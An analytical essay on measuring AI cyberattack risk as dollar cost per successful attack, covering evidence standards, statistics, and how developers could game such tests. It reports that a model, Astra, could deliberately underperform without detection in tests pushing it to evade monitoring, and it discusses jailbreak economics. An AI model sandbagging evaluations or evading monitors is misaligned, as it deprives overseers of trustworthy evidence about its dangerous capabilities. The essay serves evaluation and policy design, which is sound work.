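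The draft calls for testing the model without safeguards because its purpose is to decide whether the model needs them. The cost per success can then also be used to measure whether the safeguards work. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each measure of risk with a measure of control, so that when risk reaches a set level, control must reach a set level too. If a success costs $2,000 without safeguards, the safeguards must add at least $8,000 to bring it back to the $10,000 threshold. A jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards) that costs $8,000 to develop adds only $80 to each break-in if the attacker can use it for 100 of them.

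### The burden of proof

Under the draft, the developer has to apply the safeguards unless it can show that the attack is expensive. OpenAI has already acted on a similar principle. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It tightened security at once and confirmed the rating more than three weeks later. It also treated GPT-5.2 as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

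If costs fall fivefold a year, an attack that is to cost $10,000 in two years' time must cost $10,000 × 5² = $250,000 today. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about three times as much money in failed runs, or $750,000 for each task. Shorter periods and lower confidence reduce the bill:

| Period the result must cover | Cost per success needed today | Failed runs for 95% confidence | Failed runs for 80% confidence |
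|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | $22,400 | $67,000 | $36,000 |
| One year | $50,000 | $150,000 | $80,000 |
| Two years | $250,000 | $750,000 | $400,000 |

At $10 a run, $750,000 pays for 75,000 runs. For comparison, the ten runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 failed to complete AISI's 32-step attack cost about $850 in total, which supports a claim that a success costs more than roughly $280. Ten tasks at $750,000 each would cost $7.5 million. A leading developer could pay that, especially since it runs its own model for less than it charges customers, but a small company or an outside evaluator probably couldn't.

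A model that meets the standard can easily fail this test. If a success really costs $1 million, four times what the draft requires, there is still a 53% chance that at least one run will succeed before the developer has spent $750,000. For a 90% chance that every run fails, the true cost has to be about $7.1 million. With ten equally hard tasks, it has to be about $71 million.

A single success doesn't prove that the attack is too cheap. The developer could keep testing, and if it reached $1.19 million with no second success, the usual calculation would again put the cost above $250,000 with 95% confidence. But that second chance means a model right at the $250,000 line would pass 7.6% of the time overall instead of 5%. The framework should therefore fix the stopping rule before the test begins.

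Suppose instead that the regulator had to prove the attack was cheap. One success would show with 95% confidence that the cost was below $250,000 only if it came within the first $12,800 of runs. Many results would not prove that the cost was either above or below $250,000. For example, a developer that spent $20,000 and saw no success could claim only that a success costs more than about $6,700. The model would need safeguards under the draft, but not if the regulator had the burden of proof.

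A false alarm costs money too. After the Hugging Face break-in and the first signs that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. Compared with these costs, a $750,000 test may be good value if it has a fair chance of showing that a model doesn't need the safeguards.

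### Cheaper evidence

A developer could save money by testing more often. If costs fall fivefold a year, four tests at six-month intervals would cost about $270,000 per task over two years, and the developer would have to forecast the decline only six months ahead each time. This doesn't work for open weights, because nobody can recall them after a bad result. A developer releasing open weights might argue that costs will fall more slowly, at the rate for a single fixed model. If that rate is 1.4-fold a year, the developer would need only about $59,000 of failed runs. But the draft lets the attacker use any public tool, so the developer would also have to show that better tools won't speed up the decline.

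An evaluator can also test each stage of an attack separately. Suppose an attack has three stages, and an agent that reaches a stage has a 5% chance of completing it. The whole attack then succeeds about once in 8,000 runs, so at $10 a run, one success costs about $80,000. Running each stage 200 times would cost at most $6,000 in total, produce about ten successes per stage, and give the overall cost to within a factor of about three. The estimate depends on starting the agent at each stage from a position it would really have reached, and the method doesn't work if the agent never completes one of the stages.

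Hints can make failures more informative. In one version of CVE-Bench, the model gets a description of the flaw, and a model that fails even with this help would rarely succeed without it. If the hint makes success ten times as likely, $75,000 of failed runs with the hint are as informative as $750,000 without it. But the factor of ten is hard to know, because the evaluator can measure it only on tasks that the model sometimes solves.

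Jackson and colleagues would combine such evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each link shows how one variable affects the probability of another. A network for the draft threshold might connect the success rate at each stage, the quality of the attacker's tools and the target's defences. An evaluator could update it after every test or real incident and see which missing fact matters most. But experts have to supply the probabilities that nobody has measured. A result with high confidence may therefore depend mostly on their opinions, and an auditor should ask how much the result would change if those opinions were wrong.

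Some developers won't need to do any of this. If the model succeeds several times in the first few thousand dollars of runs, the attack is clearly cheap and the test can stop. A sensible evaluator would therefore start with the attempts most likely to work, using a good harness and an expert's help, and pay for a long series of runs only if those fail.

### Gaming the line

A developer that wants to avoid the safeguards can make an attack look expensive in several ways, the easiest of which is to waste money on each test run. It could reach $750,000 with 7,500 runs at $100 instead of 75,000 runs at $10. If the extra $90 doesn't raise the chance of success, an attacker who spends $10 per run might pay as little as $25,000 per success, a tenth of the $250,000 that the developer claims to have shown. The regulator should therefore approve the harness and the spending cap on each run in advance,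 or have someone other than the developer choose them.

The developer also sets the price of its tokens, and doubling that price would double the measured cost of every attack without changing what the model can do. For a closed model, the higher price would deter some attackers, but the developer could lower it after the test, and attackers with subscriptions may pay far less than the list price. Valuing tokens at the price of a comparable open-weight model would remove the developer's incentive to raise its price to make attacks look more expensive.

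Refusals can also bias a result. On OpenAI's multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored below the experts' consensus of 80%. If the questions it refused counted as passes, its score would rise above the consensus, to 83.3%. OpenAI published both results, but a less careful developer could choose whichever count suited it. A cost test should exclude the cost of refused runs from the money spent on genuine attempts.

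The rule of three also assumes that the model is trying to succeed. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. A model that did this in a dangerous-capability test would keep failing, and each failure would raise the calculated price of a success. Paying for more attempts would not correct this, so the developer needs separate evidence that the failures are not deliberate.

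Even if a test is run honestly, a $10,000 threshold treats nearly equal costs differently, since an attack that costs $9,900 triggers safeguards and one that costs $10,100 does not. Jackson and colleagues criticise yes-or-no thresholds for this reason. A framework could make the change more gradual by using several bands, for instance monitoring below $100,000, access for verified customers only below $10,000, and no release below $1,000. Each band would need its own evidence, but one set of runs could provide it for all of them.

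### Why keep a success rate?

Anterola and colleagues propose a simpler rule that would require safeguards once a model can complete AISI's 32-step attack at all, with a fixed harness and 100 million tokens per run. They chose a threshold of zero because people could argue that any other rate, such as 5%, should be 4% or 6% instead. A $10,000 threshold is even more open to this objection, since reasonable guesses about attackers could justify any figure between $1,000 and $50,000.

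The proposed rule would trigger the safeguards once the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval for the success rate is above zero. It is meant to avoid acting on a single lucky run, but the lower end is above zero after one success in any number of runs, so a single success would still trigger the safeguards. That may be acceptable, because a genuine success does show that the model can carry out the attack.

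Their rule doesn't require token prices, a forecast of how they will fall, or an estimate of criminals' budgets. Another evaluator can repeat the test years later and compare the results directly. The test is also much cheaper to run, but passing it is much weaker evidence. A model that succeeds in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. At $85 a run, each of that model's successes would cost $1,700 on average, well below the draft line.
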